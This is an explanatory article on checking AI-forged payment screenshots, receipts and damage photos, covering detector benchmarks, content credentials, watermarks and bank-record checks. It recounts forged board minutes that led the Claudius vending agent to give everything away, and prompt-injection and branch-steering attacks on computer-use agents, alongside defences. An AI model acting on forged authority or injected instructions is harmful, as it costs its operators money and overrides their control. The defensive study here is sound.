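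A genuine card shows traces of how it was manufactured. Laser engraving and offset printing leave different textures, and iridescent ink glitters in a way that a flat drawing doesn't reproduce. An examiner can compare these details with those on a known genuine card. But the study is one expert's visual assessment of generic examples rather than copies of real documents, and it didn't measure error rates. It is good evidence that generators made recognisable mistakes, and weaker evidence about how many forgeries a bank's automated check would catch.

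We can conclude little about screenshots from this result, because they have no ink, plastic or hologram. An uploaded picture of a card also lacks much of this evidence. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity fraud, notes that a fully generated document need not involve any physical card. A checker then has to rely on other evidence, such as whether the layout follows the official template and the fields are consistent with each other.

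The original file of a digital document can offer more evidence than a picture of it. A PDF bank statement, for example, records its fonts, internal structure and often the software that produced it. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) describes a program that compares these features with the usual format of the organisation that issued the document. At its standard setting, the program flagged all the simpler forgeries and no genuine documents. Without the issuer's format to compare against, it flagged every document, genuine or forged.

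These perfect scores probably come from a very small test, since the published detection rates change only in steps of ten percentage points. One careful forgery also passed as authentic. The forger had rewritten a date in a font already used on the page, saved the whole file again and restored the original metadata. This left the program nothing to detect, though a digital signature from the issuer would have exposed the change. If the customer sends a screenshot of the statement instead of the PDF, even a careless forgery loses its traces in the fonts, save history and metadata.

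### Photos of damaged goods

Refund claims often rest on photos instead of documents. A customer can photograph an intact mug and have an AI tool add a crack. *FraudBench* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recreates such claims by having six generators add damage to 988 real photos of undamaged goods and services. It tests 11 vision-language models on the resulting 5,928 fakes and on 1,012 photos of real damage.

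On average, the models recognised 94.7% of the real photos as genuine but caught only 19.7% of the fakes. The detection rate was lowest for fakes made with GPT Image 2, at 8.0%. Since the models also flagged 5.3% of the genuine photos, they could barely tell this generator's fakes from real damage. The project page compares the detection rates with 50% for random guessing, which makes the models look worse than they are, because random guessing would also flag half the genuine photos.

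People caught between 42% and 71% of the fakes, depending on the generator, and wrongly rejected 21% of the genuine photos. Specialised detectors varied even more:

| Detector | GPT Image 2 fakes caught | Grok Imagine fakes caught | Genuine photos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeLens, trained on GenImage | 96.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Effort, trained on Chameleon | 82.8% | 82.4% | 94.9% |
| IAPL, trained on SD-v1.4 | 97.3% | 89.5% | 50.1% |
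| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 19.9% | 1.8% |
| People | 42.0% | 50.9% | 20.7% |

ForgeLens had the best balance overall. It caught almost every fake from five of the six generators but missed most of those made with Grok Imagine. The version of ForgeLens trained on a different set of images did worse on most generators, so a shop can tell little about how well a product will work from its name alone. It would have to test the exact version on recent forgeries.

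When Gemini 3 Flash was given several photos from the same review, together with the text, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on real and fake photos) rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. Several photos of a cracked mug are harder to fake than one, because the position and shape of the crack have to match in all of them. Adding the review text to a single photo made almost no difference.

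### Twenty forgeries in a thousand screenshots

A detector's usefulness to a shop also depends on how many of the screenshots it receives are forged. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 are forged, and the shop uses Claude Opus 4.6, which performs as it did on SynCred-Bench. The model flags 69.5% of forged images (its true positive rate), so it catches about 14 of the 20 forgeries. It also flags 4.0% of genuine images (its false positive rate), or about 39 of the 980 genuine screenshots.

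Of the 53 flagged screenshots, only about a quarter are forged. In general, if π is the share of forgeries among all the screenshots, the chance that a flagged one is forged is

$$P(\text{forged} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Here TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With π at 2%, the judges from SynCred-Bench would produce these results:

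| Judge | Forgeries caught | Forgeries missed | Honest senders flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 39 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 9 | 22 | 34% |
| Hive AI | 15 | 5 | 9 | 63% |
| People, majority of five | 13 | 7 | 265 | 5% |

Hive AI catches only one more forgery than Opus but flags 30 fewer honest senders. When forgeries are rare, a small difference in the false positive rate matters more than a similar difference in the true positive rate. Claude Sonnet's F1 score of 0.975 on receipts also depended on a high share of forgeries. With the same true and false positive rates but only 2% forgeries, the score would be 0.36.

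The 39 false alarms are a rough estimate. They are based on the 4.0% false positive rate for Opus in the SynCred-Bench paper's table, but the paper's text gives 5.0%, which would mean 49 false alarms. The test also had only 450 real images, so a measured rate of 4.0% is compatible with a true rate between about 2.5% and 6%, or 25 to 61 false alarms. The researchers had edited some of the real images to imitate faxes and cropped copies, so the rate for ordinary customers' screenshots may differ.

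At $1,480 per laptop, catching 14 forgeries would save the shop about $20,000, and missing 6 would cost it about $9,000. The detector is therefore worth using if a flag only prompts someone to check the shop's bank account. If the shop refused every flagged order, it would turn away almost three honest customers for every forger. Yang and colleagues warn against accusing anyone of forgery based on a detector alone.

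All these figures are for 20 forgers who generate their screenshots with AI. They could instead edit the text of a real bank page in their browser, which costs nothing. If they get the details right, a detector that examines the picture will flag their screenshots about as often as genuine ones. At a false positive rate of 4.0%, it would catch about one of the 20 and still flag 39 honest senders.

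## What signatures and watermarks can prove

Forgery detectors look for traces that a forger left by accident. Some cameras and AI tools mark their images so that software can check each image's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it was changed. The mark can be a content credential, which is a signed record stored in the image file, or an invisible watermark, which is a faint pattern in the pixels.

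If the laptop buyer used an AI tool to generate the bank's confirmation page, a signature or watermark could reveal that, but neither can show that the buyer paid the $1,480.

### How a content credential works

The standard for content credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google and OpenAI. When a participating tool saves a picture, it creates the credential in three steps:

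1. It writes a list of statements about the file, called assertions, such as which tool made it and when.
2. It calculates a hash of the image data and adds it to the list. A hash is a short number that works like a fingerprint. The SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different result.
3. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the tool's maker should have.

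C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification calls the resulting package a manifest. According to ImgKey, a site about the standard, the hash leaves out the part of the file that holds the manifest. Otherwise, adding the manifest would change the hash.

To check the picture, the shop's software recalculates the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then uses the maker's public key, which anyone can have, to confirm that the matching private key produced the signature. Finally, it checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

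Each check blocks a different kind of tampering. Suppose the buyer has a signed picture showing $14.80 and changes the amount to $1,480:

- If the buyer leaves the manifest alone, the hash no longer matches the picture.
- If they also replace the hash, the signature no longer matches the record.
- If they sign the new record with a key of their own, the hash and signature both match, but the signer isn't on the trust list.
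- If they delete the manifest, there is nothing left to check, and the file looks like any other unsigned picture.

ImgKey notes that even when a certificate is on the trust list, someone may have stolen its key or misused it within the company.

### How an invisible watermark works

Google DeepMind's SynthID is the most widely documented watermark for AI-generated images. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks trained together. After a generator has finished a picture, the encoder changes its pixels slightly. The detector learns to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, even after everyday changes such as compression. Training looks for the pair of networks that achieves

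$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))), +1) + \ell(g(\tau(x)), -1)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, f(x)) \le \epsilon$$

Here *x* is a picture, *f* the encoder, *g* the detector and τ a random change to the picture. The first term penalises the detector for missing a watermark, and the second for finding one that isn't there. The condition on the right limits the visible difference *d* between the marked and unmarked pictures to ε. A higher limit would make the watermark easier to detect but also easier to see.

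The detector gives each picture a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a watermark. Gowal and colleagues recommend comparing it with the scores of *n* pictures known to be unmarked:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high}}{n + 1}$$

Suppose 4 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the buyer's screenshot. Then *p* is 5/10,000, or 0.05%, so the score would be very unusual for a picture without a watermark. A similar comparison with marked pictures shows whether the score would be unusually low for a picture with one. If the score would be ordinary for both kinds, the system can report the result as inconclusive.

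A watermark can also carry a short code, such as one that identifies the company whose generator made the picture. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, holds 136 bits in a 512 × 512-pixel image.

### Cropping, compression, screenshots and photos of screens

Copying a file unchanged preserves its content credential, but resizing the file, converting it to another format, or uploading it to a website or app can break or remove the credential. A screenshot of a signed picture is a new file made from the pixels on the screen, so it doesn't contain the original credential. A photo of the screen doesn't either, although a camera that supports C2PA may attach a new one.

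Watermarks are much more durable. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photos with 30 everyday changes, applied at random strengths and then at the harshest setting. They set the threshold so that about 0.1% of unmarked photos caused a false alarm. The table gives the share of watermarks detected, with results for WAM, an open watermark from Meta and the best rival overall:

| Type of change | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, harshest setting | WAM, harshest setting |
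|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as rotation | 99.98% | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Image quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.38% |
| Several changes combined | 99.96% | 98.06% | 55.96% |
| All 30 changes | 99.98% | 99.72% | 83.37% |

The code inside the watermark was more fragile. Under the harshest combinations, the detector read 89.5% of the code's 136 bits correctly and got about 14 wrong. Unless the code includes enough redundancy to correct such errors, a shop might learn that a picture has a watermark but not whose it is.

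These are Google's own results, and the test used ordinary photographs. Gowal and colleagues say that images with little structure are harder to mark invisibly, that watermarks in them may be less robust, and that a developer may choose not to mark nearly uniform images at all. A bank's confirmation page is mostly white, with few colours, so the detection rate for forged bank pages could be lower.

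Screenshots often preserve an image's watermark. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Snopes found Google's SynthID watermark in a screenshot of a fake hospital photo of US senator Mitch McConnell, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. But OpenAI, which also uses SynthID, warns that screenshots, cropping and JPEG conversion can make its signals harder to detect, and that heavy cropping or compression can make a watermark undetectable.

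It is less clear whether a SynthID watermark survives when someone photographs a screen. The camera adds glare, blur and a change of angle, and none of the six categories in Gowal and colleagues' results covers this. Researchers have built other watermarks for this purpose. *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* (2026) describes one that a program can read from a photo of a screen, and that also identifies which screen it was. That result doesn't show that SynthID would survive too.

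Small AI edits can escape marking too. When Google added SynthID to a Google Photos editing tool, it warned in *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) that some edits, such as changing the colour of a small flower, might be too small to label and detect. The altered numbers in AIForge-Doc also took up very little of each image, so a watermark might be undetectable in many similar forgeries.

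A forger can also try to remove the watermark. In *MarkNull* (2026), attacks defeated SynthID in a test on 20 generated images. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

### Which companies mark their pictures

OpenAI has attached content credentials, a form of metadata, to generated images since 2024. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that it would also add the SynthID watermark, which can survive when the metadata doesn't. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, confirms that the new image generator uses both. OpenAI makes an exception for some models that it is about to retire, including gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5, when developers use them through its API.

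Google says it watermarks all its AI-generated images. It had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, and IT Brief New Zealand later reported more than 100 billion images and videos. Google also attaches content credentials to images from Nano Banana Pro, according to its announcement *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Claude attaches them to the PNG, JPG and SVG files it produces, according to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*.

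Some cameras sign real photos. On Google's Pixel 10 phones, the built-in camera app attaches a credential to every photo, 9to5Google reports.

A forger can avoid all these marks by using a generator that doesn't add them, or by editing the bank's page in a browser instead.

### Whether models check the marks

Claude and OpenAI's models don't process image metadata, so a content credential doesn't affect their answers, even if it's valid. An image may also lose its credential before it reaches the model. In the OpenAI forum thread *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a user reported that a picture's credential was missing from the copy available in the chat, although OpenAI's checking website found both the credential and the watermark in the original.

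A SynthID watermark is part of an image's pixels, so it reaches the model. But the model's vision encoder can't read it, because that requires SynthID's own detector.

Google's Gemini app comes closest to an exception. A user can upload a picture and ask whether AI made it, and the app checks for Google's SynthID watermark. Search Engine Journal reported that Google extended these checks to Search in May 2026 and was adding checks for content credentials.

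A shop that wants to use these signals must therefore run the checks separately and give the model the results as text. Its software should check the original file before shrinking or converting it. OpenAI offers a public website and a programming interface for this, but says the interface finds only OpenAI's own signals. A picture from another company's generator comes back as "not_detected", just like a genuine screenshot, so the shop would need several checkers.

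OpenAI's checks are free up to a usage limit. Organisations can apply for a higher limit for work such as fact-checking and research, but not currently for commercial fraud prevention. The default limit might be enough for a small shop but not for a large marketplace that checks every refund claim.

### How to interpret the results

A valid credential from a trusted signer shows which tool or device signed the file and that nobody has changed the picture since. If the signer is an image generator and the buyer claims to have taken an ordinary screenshot, the shop has good reason to doubt the buyer.

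If a picture carries a watermark, a participating AI tool very probably made or processed it. The watermark doesn't show how much of the picture the tool changed, and it doesn't prove fraud. An honest buyer might have asked ChatGPT to hide their home address on a genuine receipt, and the edited copy could carry a watermark. The shop still shouldn't rely on that copy, because the tool may also have redrawn the digits. But it should check its bank account before accusing anyone.

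If the picture carries neither mark, the shop learns almost nothing, because most genuine screenshots carry neither. Let π again be the share of forgeries, and *m* the share of those forgeries with a mark that the shop's checks can find. If genuine screenshots never trigger the checks, the chance that an unmarked screenshot is forged is

$$P(\text{forged} \mid \text{no mark}) = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)}$$

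Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 screenshots are forged, and that 8 of the 20 have a detectable mark, so *m* is 0.4. That leaves 12 forgeries among the 992 unmarked screenshots, so the absence of a mark lowers the chance of forgery only from 2% to 1.2%. If 18 of the 20 had a detectable mark, the chance would fall to 0.2%.

The marks are still useful when they are present. If the false alarm rate of 0.1% also held for screenshots, a watermark check would wrongly flag about one of the 980 honest senders. Claude Opus 4.6, judging from the pixels alone, would wrongly flag about 39 at the rate Yang and colleagues measured. A watermark is therefore much stronger evidence than a model's classification, but only about how someone made the picture.

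### A valid signature on a false payment

Suppose the buyer opens the confirmation page for the $14.80 cable, changes the amount to $1,480.00 with the browser's developer tools, and photographs the laptop's screen with a Pixel 10. The camera app records the device, calculates the hash and signs the file. The buyer sends the original file, and the shop's software finds that the hash matches, the signature is valid and the signer is trusted.

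Every statement in the credential is true. A real phone took this photo, and nobody has altered it since. But the shop never received $1,480. The browser displayed a false amount, and the camera recorded it accurately.

A watermark check wouldn't help, because no AI tool was involved. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) reviews ways for software to recognise photos of screens, for instance by their blurred edges, but the shop already knows that the photo shows a screen, since the buyer never claimed otherwise. It wouldn't help if phones signed screenshots too, because the signature would confirm only that the phone had displayed those pixels.

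The signature may even make the problem worse if the shop's software shows an employee a green "verified" label with no explanation of what was verified. C2PA (2025) itself says content credentials are not a cure-all for misinformation, and OpenAI warns that its signals don't guarantee that content is accurate or presented in the right context.

The cryptography works as intended here, but the signer has no information about the payment. A phone maker's key can authenticate a photo, and an AI company's key can authenticate its generator's output. Only a signature from a bank that handled the transfer, covering the amount, recipient and date, could authenticate the payment itself.

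## Basing decisions on records instead of pictures

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal let an AI agent called Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom. Anthropic wanted outsiders to look for the agent's weaknesses, and its partner Andon Labs built the system. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the chat app Slack. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and had the job of supervising Claudius.

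According to the Journal's article, which To Vima reprinted, the reporter Katherine Long showed Claudius a PDF that described the business as a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the paper's staff. She also forged minutes of a board meeting, with people from the Slack channel as directors. The minutes said the board had suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour Cash, who accepted the news after the two agents discussed it, and everything in the machine became free.

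An earlier version of Claudius, based on an older model, was fooled without a document. Another journalist cited a company rule that didn't exist, and Claudius cut all prices to zero. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313* lists losses greater than the machine's initial budget.

Both agents understood the forged minutes but didn't check them with anyone who had the authority to confirm them. Anthropic or Andon Labs could have settled the matter with one message, as long as it came through a channel the journalists couldn't post in. Asking the directors named in the minutes wouldn't have helped, because they were customers who wanted free snacks. Neither would asking Seymour Cash, which had only Claudius's account of the same forged papers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) adds that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

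Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as instructions and chat history filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. A shorter history might have made Claudius more suspicious, but it wouldn't have shown whether the minutes were real. In its own offices, Anthropic got some of its best results by forcing Claudius to follow procedures, such as looking up prices and delivery times before making an offer. A similar procedure for checking claims about who ran the business could have stopped the coup.

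### Exact format and trusted source

The advice to use structured data instead of pictures mixes up two properties. Data has an exact format if a program can read each value without interpreting an image. A source is trusted if the party who gains from a false answer can't alter it. Either property can occur without the other:

| | Trusted source | Untrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact format** | The bank's record of a transfer, which the shop's software requests from the bank | The code of a web page, written by a seller |
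| **Picture** | A screenshot that the shop's software takes of the shop's own ledger | A screenshot that the buyer sends |

A model may misread a 3 as an 8 in the ledger screenshot, but the buyer cannot forge the screenshot. Cropping the image or reading it twice can therefore solve most of the problem. A program can read every character of the seller's web page correctly and still collect false information, because the seller may have lied.

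Whether a source can be trusted depends on the decision. A shop can trust its ledger when a customer claims to have paid, but not when it suspects its bookkeeper of theft.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows how an advertiser can manipulate a page's DOM, the structured description that a browser builds from the page's code. The researchers placed fake cookie notices inside adverts to lure an agent to another website. As a defence, a second model checked each intended click against the DOM. The check blocked clicks on Google's standard image adverts because they sit in a frame labelled "Advertisement". But some adverts contain the advertiser's own code. In those, the fake notice replaced the "Advertisement" label with a cookie frame, and the check failed.

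### Screens, accessibility trees and APIs

An exact format can still make software much easier for an agent to operate. Besides the DOM, an agent can use the accessibility tree, which programs provide for screen readers and which lists the buttons, fields and text in a window. It can also use an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program uses to request data or actions from another.

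Developers turned to screenshots partly because accessibility trees are inconsistent and volatile and scale poorly, according to *GUICrafter* (Fan et al., 2026).

In some tests, models have done far better with APIs and files than with screenshots. Xie and Chen (2026), in *ASIL*, had models do the same 380 tasks in 15 applications, either by clicking on screenshots or by using structured data and commands such as "modify file". With structured data, GPT-5.4 completed 81.6% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 81.2%. With screenshots, they completed 6.6% and 26.6%. In one spreadsheet task, the screenshot agent got stuck pasting the same thing repeatedly, while the structured-data agent wrote the whole result in one step.

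The comparison is biased towards structured data, because only those prompts included hints based on the test for success. The hints probably don't explain most of the gap, though, because on a sample of 30 tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 29 with hints and 26 without.

A newer study, Aggarwal and Welleck's *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026), found hardly any difference. Gemini Flash models moved through 3D scenes and marked objects in scans and videos, using either a screen or a text API with the same functions. The scores differed by at most four points, and the screen did better in two of the four tests. The researchers had built these screens for the agent, so an old accounting program might be harder to use. Still, accuracy may become a weaker reason to prefer APIs as models improve. The shop would have to ask its bank about the laptop payment even if its model never misread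 a screen.

### Checking a bank transfer

In WeLiveSecurity's *Beyond the screenshot*, the security company ESET recommends giving original records, transaction references and system logs more weight than screenshots. For the $1,480 laptop, the shop could do this as follows:

1. It treats the screenshot as the buyer's claim to have paid.
2. The model extracts the identifiers, such as the transaction reference, amount and order number.
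3. A program uses them to search the shop's own bank account, through a connection that the shop set up in advance. It never uses a link or phone number from the picture, which could lead to the forger.
4. The program compares the bank's record with the order.
5. If they match, it releases the laptop. If not, it holds the order and alerts an employee.

The comparison in step 4 is between the record and the order, so the screenshot doesn't have to be right. Suppose the buyer is honest and typed the order number into the transfer's message field, but the model misreads one digit of the reference in the shrunken screenshot:

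| Field | Model's reading | Bank's record | Shop's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 48713306 | 48718306 | – |
| Amount | $1,480.00 | $1,480.00 | $1,480.00 |
| Order number | 20318 | 20318 | 20318 |
| Status | "Payment successful" | Settled | – |

A search for 48713306 finds nothing, so the program searches again by order number, finds the payment and releases the laptop. If it had treated the failed search as proof of forgery, the shop would have accused an honest buyer because its model misread a digit. If 48713306 had belonged to someone else's payment, the order number would have differed and the program would have held the laptop.

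Searching by amount alone could match the wrong payment, because another customer may have bought the same laptop that morning. The program also has to mark each payment as used, or a buyer could pay once and claim two laptops.

The order number makes the screenshot almost unnecessary, except as a reason to check for the payment now. The shop could search for payment 20318 as soon as the buyer writes, or every few minutes without waiting for a message.

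If the bank's reply to a search shows no matching payment, the transfer may be fake or may not have arrived yet, so the program should hold the laptop and search again later. If the bank doesn't reply, the shop still doesn't know whether the payment arrived. The program should try again and, if the connection stays down, ask an employee to log in to the account or phone the bank. It shouldn't fall back on the screenshot, because a forger could then wait for an outage and use a fake one.

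The system must also prevent the model from skipping the check. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) applies a principle called complete mediation, which it traces to a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder. Every security-relevant operation has to pass a checkpoint that is independent of the program it constrains. In the shop, the model can request the laptop's release, but only the checking program can order it. A buyer therefore can't get the laptop by persuading the model that the bank is down.

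Anthropic applied this principle to purchases in its own offices. It gave the agent Claudius no payment interface, so Claudius had to check with a human before buying anything. For discounts and free items, Anthropic relied on Seymour Cash, which approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *q* be the chance that a picture is false, *r* the chance that a check would reveal this, *L* the loss from accepting a false picture, and *c* the cost of the check. Without the check, the shop loses *qL* on average. With it, the shop pays *c* and still loses *q*(1 − *r*)*L* from the false pictures that the check misses. The check is therefore worthwhile if

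$$q \cdot r \cdot L > c$$

Suppose 2% of pictures are false, a check catches 90% of those, and each check costs $2 in employee time. A customer asks for an $8 refund and sends a screenshot that appears to show a double charge. Checking it saves 0.02 × 0.9 × $8, or about 14 cents on average, which is less than the check costs, so the shop should pay the refund without checking. For the $1,480 laptop, a check saves $26.64 on average and is clearly worth $2. A check breaks even when the possible loss is about $111.

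If an automatic lookup costs one cent, the break-even point falls to 56 cents, so the shop should check the $8 refund too. The cost of a lookup should include any delay for honest customers, which can matter more than the employee's time.

The value of *r* depends on the kind of check. A forgery detector can't distinguish a carefully edited bank page from a genuine one, but a lookup in the shop's account will almost always show that the money never arrived.

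### When the forger picks the picture

The rule treats *q* as fixed, but forgers adapt. If the shop never checks refunds below $111, they will ask for $100. They can also ask for $8 fifty times and take $400, so the shop should apply the rule to each customer's total. If forgeries rise above 28% of the $8 claims, the $2 check becomes worthwhile even for those claims, but by then the shop has already paid many forged ones.

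Average error rates have the same weakness. Suppose a model accepts 1% of the forged pictures in a test. If its errors are random and independent, a forger who tries 100 different pictures has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). The forger can then reuse whatever worked, perhaps the same layout with a new order number, and may succeed nearly every time. The test's 1% error rate would then be a poor guide to the shop's losses, because the forger chooses which pictures to send.

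Random checks can help because the forger can't predict them. Let *s* be the share of claims that the shop checks, *R* the refund, and *F* what a forger loses when caught, such as a blocked account. The forger's expected gain is

$$(1 - s r)\,R - s r F$$

This is negative if *s* is greater than *R* / (*r*(*R* + *F*)). If the refund is $8 and the account is worth $72 to the forger, checking just over 11% of claims is enough, at an average cost of about 22 cents per claim. But if the forger can open a new account for free, *F* is zero and *s* would have to be more than 100%, so even checking every claim leaves the forger with some profit, because the check misses one forgery in ten. The shop would have to make new accounts harder to open, or require stronger evidence for refunds until an account has some history.

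### Keeping screen content out of an agent's plan

The office manager's agent is allowed to spend up to $600 on a printer. It has a similar problem at every step, because any page it reads may contain a prompt injection, such as the demand for a five-year warranty in the review.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL, a design originally made for agents that use text-based tools. It divides the work between two models. The planner receives the manager's request and never sees the screen. It writes a complete program in advance, with branches for situations that might come up, such as closing a cookie notice if one covers the page or stopping if the price is above $600. The second model looks at the screen and gives the program the information it needs, such as where the order button is. Since the planner has already fixed every step, the review can't add one that buys a warranty.

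Planning without seeing the screen is hard. The average plan was 213 lines long and made 41 calls to other functions, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for text-based tools. About half of the steps in the longer plans were fallbacks for situations that never occurred.

The researchers report that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. This figure comes from 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection. The protected version solved 57% of them with five attempts at each, and 28% with a single attempt. These results slightly overstate the loss in performance, because unprotected Claude would probably also fail some of these tasks on a second try.

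The design is also vulnerable to what the researchers call branch steering. An attacker can't add a step to the plan, but can trick the agent into taking the wrong branch. Most plans for browsing the web include a step that closes cookie notices, so an advert that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click it and send the agent to the attacker's site. In tests reported in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), 65 of 74 attacks of this general kind succeeded against CaMeL.

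The researchers' own design, COBRA, blocked all the attacks in its main test, which covered 199 cases. Before the agent sees any page, COBRA attaches limits to each branch of the plan, such as which websites the agent may contact and which values it may send. A program between the agent and the internet then checks outgoing requests against those limits. Requests are easier to check than clicks, because a click on "Place order" and a click on an invisible button in the same spot look identical but can send different requests. If the plan needs a value that no trusted source provides, such as a delivery address, COBRA is supposed to ask the user, which it did in 20 of 22 cases.

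COBRA's limits work best when it has a description of what each website lets users do. Without one, it can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. In a separate test, all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded without these descriptions, and none succeeded with them.

COBRA can't establish whether a branch's condition is true. Zingrillo and colleagues mention checkout requests that contain only item numbers, not the total. The price then has to come from the screen, where an advert or review could display a false one. Checking the printer's price against the $600 limit would again depend on a picture, unless the agent could get the price from the seller's API.

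*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the guesswork by planning one action at a time. Before the planner sees a page, a browser extension covers reviews, adverts and other outside content with labelled blocks. The planner writes a short program for the next action, such as copying the text from a certain block into the "Description" field. A separate model reads the block, and its answer can be used only as the program specifies. If a review told the agent to change the title, that instruction would just be copied into the description.

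These are the shares of tasks that agents completed with and without each kind of protection:

| Design and model | Tasks | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 desktop tasks chosen because unprotected Claude solved them | 100% | 28.4% |
| CaMeL, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 339 desktop tasks | 17.7% | 15.0% |
| COBRA, Claude Sonnet 5 | 361 desktop tasks, up to five attempts | 51.0% | 38.8% |
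| CaMeL, average of three setups | 400 web tasks | 55.1% | 13.2% |
| Secure-CUA, average of three models | 400 web tasks | 55.1% | 53.6% |

The small loss for UI-TARS makes CaMeL look better than it is, because the protected version used a stronger model for planning. Secure-CUA's result is more impressive because it comes close to the unprotected agents on the tasks where CaMeL did badly, but it took about three times as long as those agents.

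Choudhary and colleagues measured these success rates without attacks. Secure-CUA's protection rests on a proof that assumes the blocks cover everything an attacker controls, and people wrote the rules for the blocks by hand. The design also trusts the website's own content, so it can't protect the manager from a dishonest printer shop.

If these rules cover a harmless button, the agent may get stuck. Leaving a malicious review visible is worse, because the protection then fails. The protection in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) therefore starts with the page content covered and uncovers only what it can identify as trusted.

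Unprotected agents have improved since the CaMeL tests. On the same family of desktop tasks, *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) reports 79.1% for an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 58.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is unclear how much of that gain would remain under CaMeL, where success depends mainly on the planner.

### Objections to relying on records

Many companies use software that can only be accessed through its screen interface. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that many important applications have incomplete or inaccessible APIs. It recommends using structured commands where they are adequate and the screen otherwise, with the same checks on permissions and sources. If the shop's bank has no API, the shop's software can log in to the bank's website and take its own screenshot, which the buyer can't forge, though the model might still misread it.

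Some software that seems to offer only a screen can also be accessed without it. Xie and Chen connected 15 applications, six of them through their files and four through built-in scripting. They could not connect programs with no readable files, scripting or API.

Records can also be wrong. An employee can enter a payment under the wrong order, and a hacker can change a database. Zingrillo and colleagues found 13 cases in a published test where a compromised server caused harm in response to a normal request. COBRA had no way to detect these cases.

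But a record can be wrong and still be better evidence than the buyer's screenshot. To fake the laptop payment in the bank's records, the buyer would have to break into the bank's systems, whereas editing a web page takes a minute. For large sums, the shop can compare records from two separate organisations, such as its bank and its payment provider. Two copies of the same database wouldn't help, because they would contain the same error.

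Checks take time and money. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that stronger protection consistently made agents slower and more expensive to run. The shop can skip a check that costs more than it saves, such as the employee's $2 check on the $8 refund.

Privacy is a more serious concern, because a model with access to the shop's bank account can see every customer's payments. The shop can avoid this by letting the model query the checking program only about whether order 20318 has been paid, and having the program return "yes", "no" or "unknown". This can even improve privacy, because the buyer no longer has to send a screenshot of their whole desktop, which may show their balance and open browser tabs.

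Some evidence exists only as an image. If a customer sends a photo of a cracked mug, the shop's records can't confirm the crack, but they can show whether the customer bought the mug, when it arrived and how many refunds the customer has already had. The shop can also decide how much it will refund based on a photo alone. For a cheap mug, it may be best to accept the photo and limit the number of refunds per customer. For an expensive vase, the shop can ask for it back and inspect it before paying.

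As models keep improving, they will misread fewer digits and accept fewer fake dialogs, which will make screenshots from trusted sources more useful. They may also get better at recognising when to check a claim, so a future Claudius might contact Andon Labs without a rule requiring it. That would be an improvement, but Claudius would still be asking someone with authority rather than studying the minutes more closely.
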